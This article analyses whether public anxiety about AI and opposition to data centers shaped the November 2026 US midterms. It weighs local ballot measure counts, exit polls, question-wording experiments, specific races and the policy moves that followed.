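Five days before the election, a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together announced a $4 million ad campaign about AI policy itself. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) described the campaign as one of a few key tests of whether anxiety about AI would affect the results. The ads attacked four House Republicans: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan.

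All four had voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for 10 years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, so it never became law. The House vote gave Democrats a decision about AI that a member of Congress had personally made, which they lacked in most data center ads.

Tomorrow Together chose the message after paying the firm Workbench Strategy to poll the four districts. Voters there were more concerned about attempts to block state AI laws than about data centers. They trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by 7 to 10 points, and majorities said that a candidate's position on AI mattered to their vote. That last result is weak evidence of salience, because people usually agree that a subject matters when a pollster brings it up. The group also released the polls to promote the ads.

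No measurement of the ads' effect had appeared by early December, and the campaign's design made the effect difficult to measure. A proper test would have required showing the ads in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with those in similar areas that didn't see them. Tomorrow Together chose four of the most closely contested districts in the country, where voters were already seeing many other ads. In three of them, the Democratic candidates had been advertising against data centers since the summer: Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin, Paige Cognetti in Pennsylvania and William Lawrence in Michigan. Many people had also voted before the ads began.

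Four districts are too few to reveal a small effect. Suppose the change in a party's vote share between elections typically varies by about 3 points among similar districts, for local reasons. The average across four districts would then vary by about 1.5 points by chance (3 divided by the square root of 4). An ad campaign that moved the vote by 1 point could decide a close race, but it would probably not show up in a comparison of the results.

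## What voters decided in November 2026

Two results of the November 3 election seem to contradict each other. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports a count for the election reference site Ballotpedia in which opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. A week later, Brent Buchanan, chief executive of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described a post-election survey in which 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote. He told a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

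### The local ballot measures

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. These included five complete bans (three in Ohio and one each in California and Florida), 12 partial bans, and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped developers or endorsed their projects. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, so officials could legally ignore them.

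*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 ballot measures, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. Maine probably accounts for most of the difference between Lundry's count and Bonatesta's, because Lundry found seven moratoriums there and Bonatesta found three. The median vote share for the side favoring restrictions was about 77%.

| Place | What voters decided | Share for restricting |
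|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | Countywide non-binding question | 88% |
| Perry, Ohio | Financial guarantees from large data centers that want tax breaks | 87% |
| Alhambra, California | Making the city's ban harder to undo | 83%, with ballots still uncounted |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings for data centers | About 80% |
| Ashville, Ohio | The village's terms for two data centers and a gas plant | About 80% |
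| Grove City, Ohio | A public vote on very large developments | 55% |
| Sprigg Township, Ohio | Zoning rules that would give the township a say over a planned data center | 53% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects | About 25% |

In Wilmington, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but voters overturned all four rezonings anyway.

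Harwood was the exception in both counts. Only 430 people voted there. The proposal covered all large industrial projects, so a resident who disliked data centers could still have voted no to avoid more red tape for a factory or grain plant.

Voters seem to have cared less about whether a measure used the words "data center" than about whether their vote would stop a data center. Lundry argues that the words made a difference. The restricting side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used them and 64% in the nine that did not. But five of those nine only set up a procedure, such as a public vote or township zoning, and averaged 51%, so the other four must have averaged about 80%. Those four were probably the Wilmington rezonings, where everyone knew what the land was for.

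Opposition came from both parties. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

A small part of the electorate voted on the measures. Lundry counted roughly 260,000 votes across all 47 measures, and a single Wilmington resident could cast four of those votes. By comparison, the two main candidates in Ohio's Senate race received about 4.4 million votes.

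### What voters told pollsters

Cygnal's 1% is hard to interpret precisely because Mills's article doesn't give the sample, the wording of the question or the other options. Fewer people would probably have chosen AI from a list that also included "cost of living" than from a list of technology issues. But the result is plausible, because two other surveys that asked for a single top issue got almost the same result.

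| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% AI |
| NBC News poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Most important issue in your vote | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
| AP Voter Poll | How important AI data centers were | About 25% crucial |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered in your vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |

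Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites the October NBC result. Lundry compiled the last three. Like NBC's exit poll, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters.

Voters in the exit poll rated each subject separately and could call any number of them a crucial or major factor. AI and data centers had the lowest share of the five subjects, at 56%, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five subjects that highly, which made it easy for a subject to reach a majority.

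The polling firm TrueDot ran an experiment that shows how much question wording affects the results. It randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves and asked the first how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote; 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in the second half, 33% said data centers had influenced them.

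The gap was 24 points, and with about 976 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce one larger than 4 or 5. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but a comparison between two random halves of one sample is difficult to bias. NBC's 56% is almost identical to TrueDot's result without the yes-or-no question, so the exit poll number might also have been closer to a third if NBC had asked that question first.

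Even a third may overstate how many people changed their vote because of the issue. A committed Democrat who disliked data centers could truthfully say the issue influenced their decision, even if they voted for Democrats as they always do. Pollsters would have to interview the same people before and after the campaign to find out whether the issue changed anyone's choice.

Surveys disagreed about which party voters trusted on AI. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI, as Axios reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). After the election, a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, which commissioned the Hart poll, is an advocacy group that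 opposes Trump's energy policy, so it had a reason to publicize the result.

But the polls also covered different subjects. "Handling AI" can make voters think of competition with China or economic growth, which Republican candidates emphasized, while data centers make them think of electric bills. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found in September that many Americans trusted neither party on AI and data centers, so a small lead for either party means little. In the same survey, 16% named AI as a policy priority, more than twice the share in December but far less than the shares who named the cost of living and jobs.

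### How both results can be true

A vote for a candidate may have little to do with data centers. CBS's exit poll found that 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, and that Republicans still voted mostly for Republican candidates. Many of these voters would presumably have supported a local ban on the same day they voted for a candidate who welcomed data centers.

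CBS also reported that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, and concluded that the opposition helped Democrats. This pattern would appear even if nobody chose a candidate because of the issue. Suppose that 54% of people voted Democratic and 44% Republican, and that 87% of the Democratic voters and 62% of the Republican voters opposed data centers, as the parties' supporters did in the CBS poll. Democratic voters who opposed data centers would be 47% of the electorate (0.54 × 0.87), and Republican voters who opposed them would be 27% (0.44 × 0.62). About 63% of the opponents would then have voted Democratic, only because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers and more people voted for Democrats.

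Questions that allow only one answer also miss voters' second and third concerns. TrueDot's survey is the best test of this because it asked the same sample both kinds of question. Only 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, but among the half who were first given the option of saying the issue had no influence, 33% said it had some.

Some voters who chose the cost of living may have been thinking of data centers. Lundry argues that a data center is the one part of the squeeze on household budgets that voters can see and vote against. When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centers, the most common answer was higher electricity bills (23%), ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Lundry also cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters thought their power bills would go up if a data center opened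 nearby.

These figures still don't show how large the overlap is. Most people in TrueDot's survey did not name bills as their main worry, which fits the Salata Institute's finding in April that quality of life mattered more. None of the pollsters cited above asked voters who chose the cost of living which prices they had in mind.

The last explanation for the lopsided results is that ballot measures took place where opposition was already organized. Wilmington's residents, for example, could not have forced a vote without a petition drive. If this were the main reason, the measures should have done much better than national opposition to data centers would predict, but the median measure got 77%, and both the NBC and CBS exit polls found that 76% of voters nationally opposed a data center in their community.

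The match is imperfect evidence, since voting for a ban is a stronger step than stating an opinion, and many of the measures were in small Ohio towns that are probably more Republican than the country as a whole. Opposition in such towns would normally be somewhat below 76%, so local organizing may have added several points. But it probably did not turn majority support for data centers into majority opposition.

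### Races where data centers were prominent

Democrats won most of the races in which data centers had received the most attention. Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted in Ohio's Senate race by 50% to 45%, with 99% of the expected vote counted, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). In the races for governor, Amy Acton defeated Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio, Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott in Texas, and David Crowley defeated Tom Tiffany in Wisconsin. Abdul El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race, according to McFall's *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms* (2026).

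In Pennsylvania's 8th District, Rob Bresnahan lost to Paige Cognetti, who had advertised against data centers since the summer. Bresnahan was one of four House Republicans whom Tomorrow Together had attacked over AI. Another, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, also lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists both men among defeated incumbents. It doesn't list the other two, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Tom Barrett, whom William Lawrence challenged in Michigan's 7th District. They may still have lost, because the list covers only lawmakers whom Newsweek rated as favorable to AI and came out the morning after the vote, when some races had no winner yet.

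Democrats also won in many places where data centers were a minor issue. They took control of both chambers of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen 2026) reports that they gained at least seven Senate seats, including the party's first Senate victory in Kansas since 1932, and more than two dozen House seats. By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had not gained seats in any chamber. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, though rarely this many.

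ABC's national voter poll of nearly 80,000 people implies that Democratic House candidates won the national vote by about 54% to 44%. Trump won the national vote by 1.5 points in 2024, so the country moved about 11.5 points toward the Democrats. The table adds that shift to each state's 2024 presidential result and compares the total with the Senate vote. D marks a Democratic lead and R a Republican one.

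| Senate race | 2024 presidential margin | Expected with the national shift | Result as of November 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | R +11 | Even | D +5 | 5 points better for Democrats |
| Texas | R +14 | R +2 | D +12 | 14 points better |
| Georgia | R +2 | D +9 | D +18 | 9 points better |
| Maine | D +7 | D +18 | D +8 | 10 points worse |

Brown did 5 points better than the national shift predicts. But in 2024, before anyone was running ads about data centers, he finished more than 7 points ahead of his party's presidential candidate in Ohio while losing his Senate seat. He had the advantage of incumbency then, but not in 2026. Still, his earlier popularity could explain his 2026 result without any effect from the nearly $28 million in Democratic ads about data centers across the state.

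The other three races show how much the candidates matter. In Texas, James Talarico faced Ken Paxton, whom the state House had impeached in 2023. Jon Ossoff of Georgia was a well-funded incumbent, and Susan Collins of Maine had won five terms in a state that usually votes for Democratic presidents. None of these states is a good comparison for Ohio, since voters in all of them had heard about data centers. An effect of a few points would also be impossible to detect among differences of 10 or more.

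Nebraska is a small counterexample. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, won there even though an ad collected by the Tech Oversight Project attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

Abbott, Ramaswamy, Tiffany and Rogers, all Republicans, had turned against data centers or the tax breaks for them by August, and all four lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had also changed position, but he won another term. Voters may have doubted the Republicans' sincerity, as their opponents urged them to, or they may have ignored the issue and rejected the Republicans for other reasons.

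### Two attempts to measure the effect

Newsweek tried to measure the effect across Congress. It had scored every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of faster AI adoption were the most likely to lose.

This conclusion requires a comparison with the Republicans who won. If 87% of House Republicans in close districts were boosters, then boosters lost no more often than anyone else. Support for the industry appears to have been common in the party, since Republicans averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's data center scores and Democrats averaged 1.97. Nearly all the defeated incumbents were Republicans, so most of them would have supported data centers whether or not voters cared about the issue. The article also gives the Senate figure as 60%,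 but two of five defeated senators is 40%.

However, an analysis that Dave Vorland posted on X, cited by Reason, found that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centers, which left Democrats with little to set them apart.

A simpler explanation is that campaigns advertise most in close races. A Democrat in a safe seat doesn't need ads about data centers to win by 30 points, while one in a toss-up district may run many such ads and win by two. The ads would then be correlated with worse results without causing them. To tell whether the ads affected results, an analyst would have to compare candidates in equally competitive districts, ideally ones where the party had spent similar amounts on everything else.

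### Was it an "AI election"?

Journalists disagreed about how to describe the result. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote for Time that anger over data centers had helped fuel the Democratic victories. An alternative headline for the article was "AI's First Big Election". Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) made the same argument. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) wrote that data centers may have done even worse than the Republicans.

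The best argument for this view is how quickly the subject took hold. According to the Tech Oversight Project, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned the big technology companies. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that campaigns of all sizes spent more than $380 million in 2026 on television ads mentioning data centers. Reason makes a similar point about the 3% who named data centers as the top issue in NBC's October poll, since practically nobody would have done so in 2024.

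An issue can also matter a great deal without deciding who wins. If both candidates promise to restrict data centers, a voter who cares only about that issue has no reason to prefer either. The issue will then seem to have no effect on the vote, even though the winner has promised restrictions. The research firm Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. On this view, the campaign changed what both parties offered before anyone voted.

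A small group can also decide a close race. Suppose 3% of Ohio's voters chose Brown over Husted only because of data centers. Each of them took a vote from Husted and gave one to Brown, so they added 6 points to Brown's margin, and he won by 5. But if half of them would have supported Brown anyway, the issue added only 3 points and he would have won without it. At Cygnal's national figure of 1%, it could have added at most 2 points. The figure in Ohio might be higher because of all the advertising, and voters who did not put data centers first could also have switched.

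The opposing argument is that an issue that 1% to 3% of voters put first cannot explain the size of the Democratic victory, a national shift of more than 11 points. *Fox News Voter Poll* (Blanton and Balara, 2026) attributes the victory to frustration over the economy, inflation, tariffs and the war in Iran, with approval of Trump at 38%. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports from the AP's survey of voters in all 50 states that most seemed exhausted by Trump. These causes reached every state, including those with few data centers, and can account for a shift of that size.

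People who voted against Republicans gave similar reasons afterward. Navigator Research's *A Winning Democratic Focus Attracted New and Old Voters Alike* (2026) surveyed 3,000 midterm voters and found that they saw Republicans as "yes men" to Trump who wanted to cut programs that working families depend on. Before the vote, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly, according to Reason, and some candidates had started to talk about other things.

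Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran ads about "Data Center Darline" and unseated Senator Darline Graham. But these defeats don't settle whether voters were rejecting the AI industry, because any group that supported Republicans in close races in 2026 was likely to lose most of them.

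The second view has better evidence on how voters chose between the parties. Republicans who disliked data centers stayed with their party, and Democrats made large gains both where the issue featured and where it did not. The first view is more convincing about policy, because candidates in both parties made promises that few of them were making a year earlier. Buchanan's own survey supports both views. Few respondents had chosen a candidate because of AI or data centers, but when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

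### What happened after the vote

Most of the winners did not take office until January, so there were more plans than new laws in the weeks after the election. In Wisconsin, Crowley had dropped his opposition to a moratorium during the campaign, under pressure from Tiffany, and had promised to end the sales tax exemption for data centers. On November 5, he told the Associated Press that he was discussing what to propose. The ideas included making developers disclose more about their water and energy use, requiring local support before a project could proceed, and protecting other customers and taxpayers from the energy costs. The AP article did not list a moratorium among these ideas.

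Democrats also won full control of the state governments in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan, so they can pass restrictions there without Republican votes. In Texas, Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centers. She will have a harder time because Democrats won the state House but Republicans kept the state Senate. State regulators also resumed issuing environmental permits in November, while Abbott was still governor. In Ohio, Republicans lost their House supermajority but kept their majority, so Acton will need some Republican votes to pass new legislation.

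In *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, Edwards (2026) asked several experts on November 12 which measures the new Democratic majorities in Congress might put first. Trump can veto any of them. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, cited NBC's projection that Democrats would win about 258 House seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 House votes if every member votes. In the Senate, Democrats had 54 seats by the morning after the election, with two races uncalled, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. A federal moratorium would therefore need many Republican supporters.

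On November 5, two days after the election, OpenAI responded with a list of new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers. It also asked federal, state and local officials to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the industry expected the winners to try to enact the moratoriums they had promised. He warned that moratoriums could lose towns tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

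Local governments could act sooner because they did not have to wait for a new Congress or governor. About a week after the election, Newsweek reported that more cities were moving to ban data centers. In December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, were due to decide whether to authorize bonds for two data center projects, and voters in Mandan, North Dakota, whether to prohibit data centers there.
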